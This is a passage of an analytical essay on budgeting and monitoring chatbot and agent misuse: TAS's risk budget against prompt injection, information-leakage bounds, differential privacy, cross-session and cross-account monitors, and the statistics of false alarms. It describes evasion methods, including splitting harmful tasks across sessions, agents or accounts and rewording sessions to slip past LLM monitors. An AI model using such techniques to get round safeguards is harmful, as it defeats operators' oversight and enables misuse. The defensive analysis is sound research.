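Ji and colleagues budget each response separately, not the whole dialogue, and leave jailbreaks to future work. If each reply has a 91% chance of staying within its budget, 20 independent replies would all do so only 15% of the time. Carrying the remaining budget over between replies would make it a conversation-level budget, but the experiments don't test this.

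### A shared budget for an agent's actions

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents TAS, a system that supervises AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or file storage. TAS carries a budget B across steps. Each step adds a cost to a running total Cₜ, so the remaining budget is Bₜ = B − Cₜ.

Before the agent takes a step, TAS samples 200 possible outputs and scores each one. It then averages roughly the worst (highest) 5% of the scores, giving slightly more weight to the highest, because a plain average could hide an action that is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. If the result is below Bₜ, the agent goes ahead. If it exactly equals Bₜ, the agent takes the step and then stops. If it is higher, TAS rejects the step, returns to the previous state and has the agent choose a different action. After about three failed tries, TAS gives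 a fixed safe response and ends the task.

The table shows attack success rates for direct prompt injection, where the attacker's instruction is in the prompt itself, and indirect injection, where it is in material that the agent reads through its tools.

| Model | Direct, no defence | Direct, TAS | Indirect, no defence | Indirect, TAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 87.75% | 43.50% | 45.50% | 13.95% |
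| GPT-5.2 | 69.80% | 48.40% | 63.15% | 42.25% |
| Average of four models | 76.89% | 45.15% | 48.60% | 29.73% |

When there were no attacks, the agents completed about as many tasks as before, but TAS needed 2.34 times as much computation. Pan and colleagues report average reductions of 48% and 70%, but the averages in their table work out to 41% and 39%.

Without the budget check, attack success on Llama3-70B went back to 87.75% and 45.50%, the same rates as with no defence. With an ordinary average in place of the worst outcomes, the rates were 69.75% and 22.25%. These results support checking the worst cases, but they don't show that sharing a budget across steps helps, because a fixed limit on each step might work just as well. Pan and colleagues compare TAS with systems that check steps separately, but those systems also score risk differently.

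The costs are designed scores, not probabilities of harm. A set of rules gives each action 0.5, 2, 6 or 12 points according to its apparent risk, then multiplies the points by factors such as 0.8 for reading and 1.8 for sending. A language model's risk rating also affects the final cost. Under the rules alone, reading an ordinary file uses 0.4 points, so 50 reads use up the budget of 20. Sending a colleague a message with a tool called "send_message" uses 10.8 points, so the agent can do it only once. If the developer had called the tool "send_email", its name would contain two of the listed danger words, and a single use would take at least 21.6 points, which exceeds the budget.

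Pan and colleagues chose 20 because it balanced safety and usefulness well in their tests. An operator could give the number a clearer meaning by calibrating it on recorded attacks, as Conf-Guard does with its threshold, so that 95% of those attacks run out of budget before they do harm.

The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 36.68% for TAS with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, another set of agent tasks. This rate is the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete, whatever the reason, and it was 43.26% with no defence, so it can't be used to estimate how often TAS blocks harmless actions.

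### How much a set of answers reveals

An agent's actions can do harm directly, but in an ordinary chat the harm often lies in what the user learns. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how far a model's answers raise someone's confidence in a forbidden conclusion. If p₀ is the asker's confidence in the correct answer before the conversation and p₁ is their confidence afterwards, the leakage is

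p₁ · ln(p₁/p₀).

If the asker's confidence in the answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but its leakage is only 0.02 because the asker still has almost no idea of the answer. In the paper's experiments, splitting forbidden biology questions into harmless-looking parts leaked about twice as much as a standard jailbreak method.

A safeguard provides (k, ε)-information censorship if the expected leakage from the answers to any k questions the asker picks is at most ε, the budget. This limit must hold for every set of prior beliefs the operator has decided to cover.

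Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple mechanism that limits the leakage from each answer to ε₁. It gives the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns an empty reply, where

t = ε₁ / (the largest expected leakage from any single answer),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If one answer could leak 1 and ε₁ is 0.05, the model answers only 5% of the time. Harmless users lose 95% of the usefulness on every question the mechanism covers.

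Over ten questions, the limits add up to 0.5. An attacker who asks the same question ten times learns everything with probability 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. The expected leakage is therefore 0.40, which is within the budget. As in a constrained Markov decision process, the budget limits only the average across conversations, so it allows full disclosure in 40% of them.

The mechanism also assumes that an empty reply reveals nothing. That is reasonable if the model refuses at random, but if it refuses only dangerous questions, a refusal can show users that they are getting close to dangerous information.

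For k answers, the general bound is

total leakage ≤ k · ε₁ + D,

where D measures how much the answers depend on one another, given what the asker already believes. Sometimes D is zero, but it can also account for the entire leak. Suppose the forbidden information is the last digit of the sum of two random digits. Either digit alone leaves all ten possibilities equally likely, so it leaks nothing. Together they raise the asker's confidence from 10% to 100%, a leakage of 2.3. An operator who can't estimate D therefore can't find the total by adding up a charge for each answer, and attacks that split up a task exploit exactly this kind of dependence.

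The bound is also non-adaptive, meaning that it covers only questions the asker fixes in advance, whereas real users choose each question based on the previous answers. The safeguard also has to ignore the history, because an attacker can ask questions in separate conversations and combine the answers elsewhere, as in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026).

Random refusals aren't the only safeguard of this kind that makes a model less useful. Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any such safeguard, a harmless user can learn a lot only if what they want to know is largely separate from the forbidden conclusion, or if the answers make an attacker more confident in permitted conclusions. The first condition fails for a nurse who asks which doses are fatal in order to avoid them, because the nurse wants almost the same information as a poisoner.

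### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measure how much each reply reveals about a target such as a hidden system prompt or whether an attack succeeds. They count in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If each reply leaks I bits about a target with K equally likely values, an attacker who accepts an error rate of ε needs at least

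N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log₂K − 1) / I

queries. For a target with 2^100 possible values and an error rate of 1%, the attacker needs 98 bits, or 980 queries at 0.1 bits each. Doubling the leak halves that number.

The paper's main formula, log₂(1/ε)/I, is simpler but fails for yes-or-no targets. For a 1% error rate it requires 6.6 bits, although one clear answer, worth one bit, settles a yes-or-no question. Jailbreak success is a yes-or-no target, so the formula doesn't give a reliable minimum for jailbreaks.

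The experimental results don't depend on that formula. Across seven models, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities behind the model's choice of words, and a few dozen when they saw its reasoning. For attackers who adapted to the replies, the number of queries was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. Attackers who only paraphrased a fixed set of prompts needed far more queries and didn't follow this pattern.

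An operator could use such measurements to decide how many attempts to allow or whether to show the model's reasoning. But in a jailbreak, these bits measure what the attacker learns about getting past the safeguards, not how much dangerous information the model discloses. Once an attack succeeds, one reply can contain a complete set of instructions, even if the earlier refusals leaked very little.

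### What noise does in differential privacy

The most developed information budgets come from differential privacy, which protects individual records in a database and inspired the approach of Glukhov and colleagues. A randomised method of answering questions is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible answers,

P(answer in S | D) ≤ e^ε · P(answer in S | D′).

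Systems usually achieve this by adding random noise. When ε is small, every answer is almost equally likely with or without a given record, so nobody can learn much about that record, whatever they already know. The operator knows the distribution of the noise and adds fresh noise each time, so the sum of the ε values for successive answers is a valid limit on the total privacy loss.

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) extends such limits to questioners who use earlier answers to choose both the next question and how much of the budget to use on it. A privacy filter halts before the total privacy loss exceeds a preset budget. With a budget of 1, it would allow answers with losses of 0.3 and 0.5, then block one with a loss of 0.4. A privacy odometer tracks the total without a preset budget. *DDUO* (2021) explains that choosing the losses along the way carries no penalty when they are added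 together. Methods of combining losses that give a lower total carry a small penalty.

Some language model systems already have budgets of this kind. *Private-RAG* (2025) answers many questions from a private collection of documents under one total budget. *ScoreShield* (2026) reports that earlier work answered 100 questions with a total ε of 10, using a separate filter for each document that removes it once its own budget is used up. An ε of 10 is a weak formal guarantee, because it allows an answer to be up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable with a document as without it. The actual leak may be much smaller.

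Ordinary dialogue has no good substitute for the noise. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, but this often changes only the wording, not the facts. Kaneko and Baldwin found that models leaked less when their output was less random, the opposite of what one would expect from protective noise. Random refusals do work, but they make the model much less useful. An operator could also have the model insert small errors, but a slightly wrong dose could kill a patient, whereas a statistician can still use a slightly wrong average.

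Also, differential privacy limits what an answer reveals about any one record, while dangerous knowledge often appears in many textbooks. So a model could satisfy a strict limit for every document in its training data and still explain a procedure that hundreds of them describe.

### Public knowledge and the order of questions

Unless answers include noise that limits leakage to every user, how much an answer leaks depends on what the user already knows. If an answer raises a specialist's confidence from 50% to 100%, it leaks 0.69 by Glukhov and colleagues' measure. If the same answer raises a novice's confidence from 1% to 2%, it leaks 0.014. A chatbot rarely has enough information to distinguish the two users. The cautious choice is to assume that every user lacks only the last piece of information, but then harmless users quickly run out of budget.

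Public knowledge adds nothing to this measure if the asker already has it. A tally of names and places counts it anyway, as it did in the harmless chats about Marie Curie. Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend their tally only for businesses that protect living people and can specify which employee details are sensitive. Exempting all public facts would go too far, since someone can assemble a harmful profile of a person entirely from public sources.

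*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) studies a questioner who infers a yes-or-no secret from harmless-looking answers. The questioner first practises on the same public model to learn how the secret affects its replies. A tally of sensitive words might stay at zero during such an attack because the replies never state the secret.

The order of the questions changes how much of the budget each answer uses, though not the total for a fixed set of answers. If two answers contain the same fact, the first uses some of the budget and the second uses none. In the example of the two digits, the first answer uses none and the second uses 2.3, whichever digit comes first, so a rule that deducts a fixed amount per answer is wrong in both examples.

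Even charges that take the history into account can give the wrong total for a single conversation. If the asker's confidence rises from 10% to 30% and then to 90%, the two steps leak 0.33 and 0.99, a total of 1.32, but the leakage from start to finish is 1.98. A safeguard should therefore compare the latest confidence with the starting confidence instead of adding up the steps.

In experiments, Glukhov and colleagues asked a model forbidden multiple-choice questions before and after showing it another model's answers, and measured how much its confidence changed. An operator could run the same test on a live conversation and withhold any reply that would take the leakage over the limit. This would require a list of forbidden questions with known answers, and a test model at least as good as the attacker at combining the information in the replies.

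## Users who adapt, restart or spread requests over accounts

Unlike a machine part rejected by an inspector, a chatbot user who meets a refusal can rephrase the request, open a new chat or sign up again under another name. The tests described so far assume that attack turns follow some fixed pattern, such as a 50% chance that the strong filter flags each one, but a strategic user chooses that pattern, often after seeing how the safeguard reacts.

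### What an attacker can change

If the operator has described harmless conversations correctly, a level-α test interrupts at most a share α of them, whatever attackers do. But attackers can influence how their turns score, which affects both the chance of catching an attack and the number of turns needed to catch it.

The strong filter flags 50% of attack turns and 5% of harmless ones. A flag adds 2.30 to the logarithm of the evidence and a turn without one subtracts 0.64, so the total rises on average only if the filter flags more than 22% of turns. If every turn is an attack turn, an e-process with α = 1% is certain to raise an alarm eventually. But if three in four turns are harmless, the filter flags only 16% of all turns and the total tends to fall. At most about a third of such attacks would ever trigger an alarm, however long they lasted, although the 1% limit on false alarms would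 still hold.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested three monitors on 26 attacks, each spread over many sessions, then used a language model to reword sessions that looked suspicious on their own. All three monitors used Claude Sonnet 4.6 but gave it different input.

| What the monitor reads | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Plain harmless histories flagged | Suspicious-looking harmless histories flagged |
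|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions in order | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 highest-ranked messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The false alarms are the same for both sets of attacks because nobody reworded the harmless histories. The rewording targeted only the monitor that reads one session at a time, but the number of attacks caught by the monitor that reads everything fell by almost as much. The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because there were only 14 histories of each harmless kind. Three false alarms in 14 histories are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 51%.

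The guarantee on false alarms may not hold when harmless users adapt to the safeguard. A nurse who rephrases a refused question looks more like an attacker than one who got an answer the first time. If the operator calibrated the test on conversations from before the safeguard existed, the data don't include these retries. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of alarms that are wrong. In the earlier SPRT example, 1 alarm in 12 was correct. If attackers learned to evade the test and it caught three of the ten attacks instead of nine, 1 alarm in 34 would be correct.

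Caps on missed attacks have no comparable protection. Conf-Guard's cap, for instance, failed in some tests on attack strategies absent from its calibration data.

### A new chat or a new account

A per-conversation budget resets with every new chat. Suppose a harmful task produces 6 units of log-evidence and the alarm boundary is 4.6. The task triggers an alarm in one conversation, but not if the user splits it over two that produce 3 units each. Restarting also helps an attacker who doesn't split the task, because each new conversation is another try.

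Some attackers spread their work over several sessions or agents. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by the security research group Cisco Talos, analyses prompt logs that attackers had left on machines running AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. It reports that splitting risky actions over several sessions and files was an effective way past the models' safeguards. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one toolkit that divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole objective.

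The logs come from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, so we can't tell from them how common the practice is. Many of these attackers also had easier options. Talos found that claiming to own the target system was often enough to get a model to help. One attacker gave up on a model with safeguards and finished the task with an uncensored one, which no budget on the first model could have prevented.

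If the operator sets the budget per account rather than per conversation, a new chat no longer resets it, but a user with several accounts has several budgets. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The accounts produced over 16 million exchanges, an average of roughly 670 each. New accounts replaced banned ones, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing its distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, timing and request metadata.

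Few attackers have the resources of an AI company. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out that each new account takes effort, especially if the operator verifies identity or payment, and that switching between accounts may look unusual. An account-level budget can therefore make an attack harder even if it can't cap the total across accounts.

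### Keeping a record of each user

Brown and colleagues also built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, which tests safeguards that remember a user's earlier conversations. Its main test set has 50 multiple-choice biology questions that a safety-trained model refused, that weak open models usually got wrong, and that strong models all answered the same way when they didn't refuse. An attacker with only a weak model therefore needs help from a stronger one. GPT-5 scored only 1.3% when asked the questions directly, mostly because it refused to answer. When a weak model split up the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, the score rose to between 45% and 51%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

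Their defence scores each prompt separately and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious from a user's history of 10 to 400 prompts. A language model then reads these together and decides whether the user is an attacker. An attacker can send harmless prompts to push old evidence out of a record of the latest prompts, but this works less well when the record keeps the most suspicious ones.

The record raised Llama-3-70B's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86. It raised the AUROC of a version of Llama Guard 3 trained on the same kind of attack only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the record helped mainly when a capable model used it.

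The results for attackers who hide among harmless requests are harder to interpret because the paper's "false positive rate" is the share of flags that are wrong, not the share of harmless users who get flagged. At a threshold that catches 90% of attackers, this rate is 81.3% if one in ten of an attacker's prompts is harmful and 82.6% if one in 4,000 is.

The results also barely change, which is odd. If these histories also have at most 400 prompts, then with one harmful prompt in 4,000, at least nine in ten "attackers" would have sent no harmful prompt, and no detector could tell them from harmless users. The 17.4% may therefore reflect little more than the share of attackers in the test.

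*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) instead keeps a permanent record of the attack components that a chatbot has supplied to each user. Experts list the components that an attack requires, such as a form that collects passwords and code that sends email. After each session, a language model marks which components the chatbot supplied, and Magnet adds them to the user's record. It flags the user once the record contains a large enough share of any attack's components. Repeated requests and harmless sessions leave the record unchanged.

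On 336 test cases, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session alone. A third monitor, which read the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions, caught 72.0%, so most of the gain came from looking across sessions and only a little from Magnet's particular kind of record.

If half the cases were attacks, the published figures imply that Magnet flagged about 3.6% of harmless cases, twice the rate of the session-by-session monitor. If 1 user in 1,000 were an attacker, about 1 flag in 49 would be correct. Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses one account and doesn't adapt to the detector. Magnet also recognises only attacks that experts have already broken down into components.

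### Linking requests from different accounts

A safeguard can also look for related requests without knowing who sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a system that does this while requests are arriving:

1. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score, using the conversation so far.
2. The system represents the conversation as a vector and places it in a cluster with similar conversations from any account.
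3. If the request looks suspicious, or the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious material, a second model reads the most suspicious entries together.
4. The second model decides whether to allow or refuse the latest request.

Most requests never reach the second model, so about 99% of traffic has almost no added delay. The test attacks were hard cybersecurity tasks that one model divided among agents in separate accounts. The harmless background traffic came from records of coding agents and web chats.

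| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The clusters helped in both settings. But a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, so the table doesn't show how many campaigns failed. False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice, because real traffic probably contains far fewer attacks for the same number of false alarms. One test stream had 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, and a false-alarm rate of 1.47% would interrupt about 400 of the harmless conversations.

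Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the system, with full access to its scores and clusters, and produced more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. Some related requests ended up in different clusters, which delayed review, so Brown and colleagues compared each request with several clusters instead of one. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt across sessions. It flagged more requests as related activity built up in other sessions, but more activity within a single conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand words. This supports assessing risk across conversations, although Brown and colleagues say that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

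The exercise also showed an exception to the rule that attackers can't affect false alarms. Ambiguous entries stayed in the clusters too long and caused many false alarms, until the system began removing duplicates and showing the second model only the most suspicious entries. When a safeguard pools evidence, how it treats a harmless request depends partly on what other people have written. A security engineer whose work resembles an ongoing attack could be refused more often without having changed how they work. A limit on false alarms would have to hold whatever else was in the cluster, and calibration on ordinary harmless traffic doesn't ensure that.

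### Whether the alarm comes in time

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures when monitors flag misuse in about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. Some transcripts contain decomposition attacks and others contain indirect prompt injections. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that achieves the attacker's goal.

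With false alarms limited to 10%, most of the monitors flagged between 78% and 96% of decomposition attacks at some point, but only 14% to 50% within that window. Most of the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. An operator might welcome some of those early alarms, but a monitor that reacts to preparation is also likely to interrupt people doing the same work for harmless reasons.

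The benchmark also includes transcripts where the agent refuses instead of taking its first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these. Anyone keeping a longer record therefore has to decide whether a refused request counts. It may be evidence of what the user wants, but it should not count against a budget for disclosed information, since the user learned nothing dangerous.

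The benchmark doesn't test restarts, multiple accounts or attackers who react to the monitor, because all its transcripts were fixed in advance and each monitor judged them one at a time. Pramod and colleagues say that good performance on it is not evidence of robustness to an intentional adversary.

### What a wider scope costs

Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or IP address, which are harder to multiply than user IDs, but these links can also group unrelated people. Suppose harmless users average 0.02 flags a month, and the operator acts on the third flag in a month. If flags arrive independently, one such user has about a 1 in 750,000 chance of reaching that limit in a given month. An office of 500 such users sharing an IP address averages 10 flags a month and has a 99.7% chance of reaching it. The operator could raise the limit for larger groups, but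 it often doesn't know how many people share an address.

Shared accounts cause the same problem. A family may use one subscription, and a company may send all its customers' conversations through a single account. Blocking the account after one person's attack cuts off everyone else.

A wider record also means testing each user more times. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per conversation and a user has 200 independent conversations a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 87%. To keep that chance to 1%, the operator would have to lower the rate to 0.005% per conversation. For an e-process, this raises the boundary from 100 to 20,000, so an attack must produce more than twice as much log-evidence before the safeguard acts.

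Heavy users may come close to a limit even when nobody crosses it. *Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes a defence against copying a model through its answers and reports tests of a suspicion score that builds up over sessions of 50 queries. None of the harmless user profiles triggered an alarm at the threshold of 0.6, but the 95th percentile of the score was 0.57 for people revising for an exam with rapid questions about definitions. An account that lasts for years will have far more than the 50 queries in each test session.

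Longer records also require the operator to keep sensitive data. A list of someone's 30 most suspicious prompts is likely to include the questions they would least want others to see, perhaps about drugs, illness or suicide. Magnet's list of components takes up much less space, but a mistaken entry could still harm the user, who would find it hard to dispute without the original text. If deleting a chat also deletes the evidence, an attacker can reset the budget at will, but keeping the evidence prevents harmless users from fully erasing their history.

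### When a budget should expire

The longer a record is kept, the more likely a harmless user's requests are to match an attack by coincidence. Suppose an attack has three components, and a harmless web developer has an independent 10% chance of asking for each one in any given year. The chance of asking for all three in the same year is 0.1%. With a permanent record, the chance that all three appear in it after ten years is 28%. If the record were cleared every year, the chance that all three would appear together in any of those ten years would be about 1%.

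If records never expire, a harmless user may therefore lose access because of unrelated projects years apart and be unable to regain it through normal use.

Expiry also helps attackers, since they can wait, but the wait can be long. If an attack needs ten components and the budget allows two a month, it takes at least five months from one account. The budget then limits how fast someone can obtain harmful help rather than how much they can obtain in total. An attacker with five accounts could still finish in a month.

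Permanent records can also help attackers if harmless behaviour counts in a user's favour. The deficit that an e-process builds up over harmless turns would carry over from one conversation to the next. After 200 harmless turns, an attack would take about 125 turns to trigger an alarm with the strong filter, so anyone who took over an old account could continue an attack for a long time before detection. CUSUM avoids the deficit, but its false-alarm probability would grow with the length of the record.

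Different budgets may need different expiry dates. Evidence of intent can reasonably expire, because an odd question from three years ago is weak evidence of what a user wants today. There is more reason to keep a disclosure budget, because a user who has learned half of a dangerous procedure still knows it after the operator deletes the record. But a permanent disclosure budget would eventually restrict harmless specialists who ask about the same subject throughout their careers.

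An operator can also combine a short-lived budget with a longer one. If it wants to interrupt at most 1% of harmless users in a year, it could allocate half of that to tests within conversations and half to a test of the whole account. The total share of harmless users interrupted would then be at most 1%, however the tests are correlated. The conversation tests could catch concentrated attacks quickly, while the account test accumulated evidence spread over several chats. Each would need a higher boundary than if it had the full 1%.

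## What happens as the budget runs down, and who bears the false alarms

Researchers stop a clinical trial when its results cross the boundary, and otherwise they continue. A chatbot operator has many options between stopping and continuing, such as having a stronger model review the conversation or giving less detailed answers. How drastic the response should be depends largely on how likely an alarm is to be correct, and when attacks are rare, most alarms are false.

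### Responses in order of cost to the user

A closer check by a stronger model burdens a harmless user least, adding a short delay at most. A clarifying question requires the user to send an extra message. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, bars models from asking users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse (OpenAI, 2025). Such a question would make an honest nurse justify an ordinary request, and an attacker could make up an answer. A question about what the user needs, such as which drug they mean, can still help the model give a narrower answer.

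A less detailed answer gives the user part of what they wanted. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training models to give such answers to questions with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. OpenAI reports that this training improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training models to refuse. An operator can also make the model more careful partway through a conversation. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives along with the conversation.

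The operator also has to decide whether to tell users when it downgrades their replies. Claude Fable 5 passed flagged requests about biology and cybersecurity to an older model and notified the user. But according to Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, another safeguard secretly weakened replies to people suspected of building competing models, until complaints led Anthropic to make it visible. Users can't object to a downgrade they don't know about, but attackers can use a visible one to learn when to change their approach.

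Refusing a single request leaves the conversation open, so an attacker can try again. Human review takes away some of the user's privacy and often comes too late to stop a harmful reply. Ending the conversation makes a harmless user lose the whole thread but may barely slow an attacker. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations* reports that when Claude ends a conversation, the user can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Unless the safeguard keeps the evidence from the abandoned version, editing lets attackers try again without the earlier attempt counting against them. The most severe response is to restrict the whole account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access.

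Some alarms warrant an offer of help instead of restrictions. Anthropic uses a classifier to detect conversations about suicide or self-harm and direct users to support. The classifier also flags fictional scenarios, which would be a serious fault if it led to refusals but matters much less when users are offered help.

One running total can trigger several responses. By Ville's inequality, the wealth of a valid e-process reaches any level w in at most 1/w of harmless conversations, so each response can have its own limit:

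| Wealth reached | Harmless conversations that ever reach it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | at most 5% | Closer check by a stronger model |
| 100 | at most 1% | Less detailed answers |
| 1,000 | at most 0.1% | Refusals |
| 10,000 | at most 0.01% | End the conversation |

With the earlier strong filter, an attack would reach the first level after about 5 turns on average and the last after about 12. The limits hold only if the operator's description of harmless conversations accounts for how people behave after a vague answer, since many will ask again.

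### Fewer than one flag in a hundred

Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is malicious, and a safeguard has the 78% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate that Anthropic reported for self-assessment. A million conversations then include 100 attacks, and the safeguard catches 78 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Only 78 of the 10,077 flags, about 1 in 129, are correct.

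The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is an assumption. At the earlier base rate of 1 in 1,000, about 1 flag in 14 was correct. To make half the flags correct at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the operator would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.0078% without lowering the detection rate.

A flag still raises the probability of an attack about 77-fold, from 0.01% to 0.77%. That justifies a closer look but seldom justifies ending the conversation. The table compares responses to 129 flagged conversations, one of them an attack. Wrongly ending a harmless conversation counts as a loss of 1, and a successful attack as a loss of 100. The other losses and the share of harm prevented are also assumptions.

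| Response | Cost per harmless user | Share of harm prevented | Total cost for 129 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Less detailed answer | 0.1 | 60% | 53 |
| Refuse the request | 0.3 | 80% | 58 |
| End the conversation | 1 | 90% | 138 |

An operator that could only end conversations or let them continue would let them continue, because ending all 129 would do more harm than letting the attack through. Giving a less detailed answer cuts the total harm almost in half. With these numbers, refusing becomes the better choice when more than about 1 in 100 flags is correct, and ending the conversation becomes the better choice when more than about 1 in 15 is correct.

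High accuracy can be misleading when attacks are rare. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a classifier, built by Anthropic and US government nuclear experts, that was 96% accurate in testing. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were an attack, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

Anthropic also reports that the nuclear classifier caught almost 95% of harmful synthetic exchanges and raised no false alarms. Those rates imply that well over half of the test exchanges were harmful, whereas such conversations are rare in practice. The absence of false alarms is the more useful result, but its value depends on how many harmless exchanges were tested. If 1 in 10,000 conversations were harmful, a developer would need roughly 30,000 harmless test conversations without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that at least half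 the flags would be correct.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

If a flag only triggers a second check, many more false alarms are acceptable at the first stage. Suppose a stronger model rereads the 10,077 flagged conversations and confirms 90% of the attacks and 2% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 70 attacks and 200 harmless conversations, so about 1 confirmed flag in 4 is correct. At three minutes each, human reviewers would need about 500 hours to read the original flags but only 14 to read the confirmed ones.

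An operator can decide what share of harmless conversations it is willing to refuse, then calculate how many false flags the first stage may raise. If the limit is 0.1% and the second stage wrongly confirms 2% of the false flags it receives, the first stage may raise an average of 0.05 false flags per harmless conversation. The expected number of wrong refusals is then 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 per harmless conversation, so at most 0.1% of these conversations contain one. If the first stage triggered refusals directly, it could raise only 0.001 false flags per harmless conversation, a fiftieth as many.

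This extra tolerance is useful because the second stage can't catch an attack that the first one missed. The operator can lower the first threshold to catch more attacks, and the main drawbacks are extra computation and delay.

However, the 2% error rate must be measured on conversations that the first stage flagged. A strong model may wrongly flag 2% of ordinary conversations but 20% of the harmless ones that the first stage flagged, since these include the nurses and security engineers. At 20%, wrong refusals could affect up to 1% of all harmless conversations, ten times the intended limit.

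### Limiting the share of flags that are wrong

A reviewer who reads flagged conversations cares about the share that are false alarms. Statisticians call the expected value of this share the false discovery rate. If R is the number of flags and V the number of wrong ones,

FDR = E(V/R), counting V/R as zero when there are no flags.

Alpha investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, limits a close relative of this rate over a long series of tests. Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, apply the idea to public databases, where many research groups test hypotheses and nobody knows how many more will follow. The quantity it limits is

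mFDR = E(V) / (E(R) + η),

where η is a constant, usually 1 − α. For a chatbot, each test could be a whole conversation, with the null hypothesis that it is harmless.

The operator starts with an allowance of αη and chooses a false-alarm level αⱼ for conversation j. The allowance falls by αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) if the conversation isn't flagged and rises by up to α if it is. It must never become negative. With α = 5% and η = 0.95, the allowance starts at 0.0475, enough for about 47 unflagged conversations at a level of 0.1%. Under alpha spending, testing would have to stop once the allowance ran out, but under alpha investing, each flag can add enough for about 50 more conversations.

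Wrong flags also earn the reward, because the procedure has no way to distinguish them from correct ones, and the guarantee accounts for this. But the operator can keep testing indefinitely only if there are real attacks to find. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attack and the classifier catches 78% of attacks, the allowance would support a false-alarm level of only about 0.0004% per conversation, roughly 2,400 times stricter than 1%. Few classifiers would still catch that many attacks at such a strict threshold.

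The next table compares a 1% false-alarm limit within each conversation with a 5% limit on the share of flags that are wrong. It assumes a million conversations and 78% detection throughout.

| Malicious conversations | Harmless ones flagged under the 1% limit | Share of those flags that are wrong | Harmless ones flagged under the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100% | Almost none |
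| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 99.2% | 4 |
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 1.3% | 20,500 |

Under the 1% limit, the safeguard interrupts at most 1% of harmless conversations however many attacks there are, but nearly all the flags may be wrong. The 5% limit keeps the flags reliable, but on a service full of attackers it would let the operator interrupt 4.1% of harmless conversations.

Attackers can also exploit the reward. A thousand crude attacks that the safeguard easily catches would allow about 53 false alarms, which could all fall on harmless users in the following hour. The share of wrong flags would stay near 5%, so controlling that share would not protect those users.

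The proof assumes that each test keeps its false-alarm level whatever the earlier tests found, which might fail if a news story prompted thousands of people to ask the same alarming question. It also assumes that the tests run one after another, whereas a chatbot's conversations overlap. Aharoni and Rosset's more general version deducts a set amount from the budget for each test, whatever the result, so an operator could at least deduct it when a conversation opens and add any reward later.

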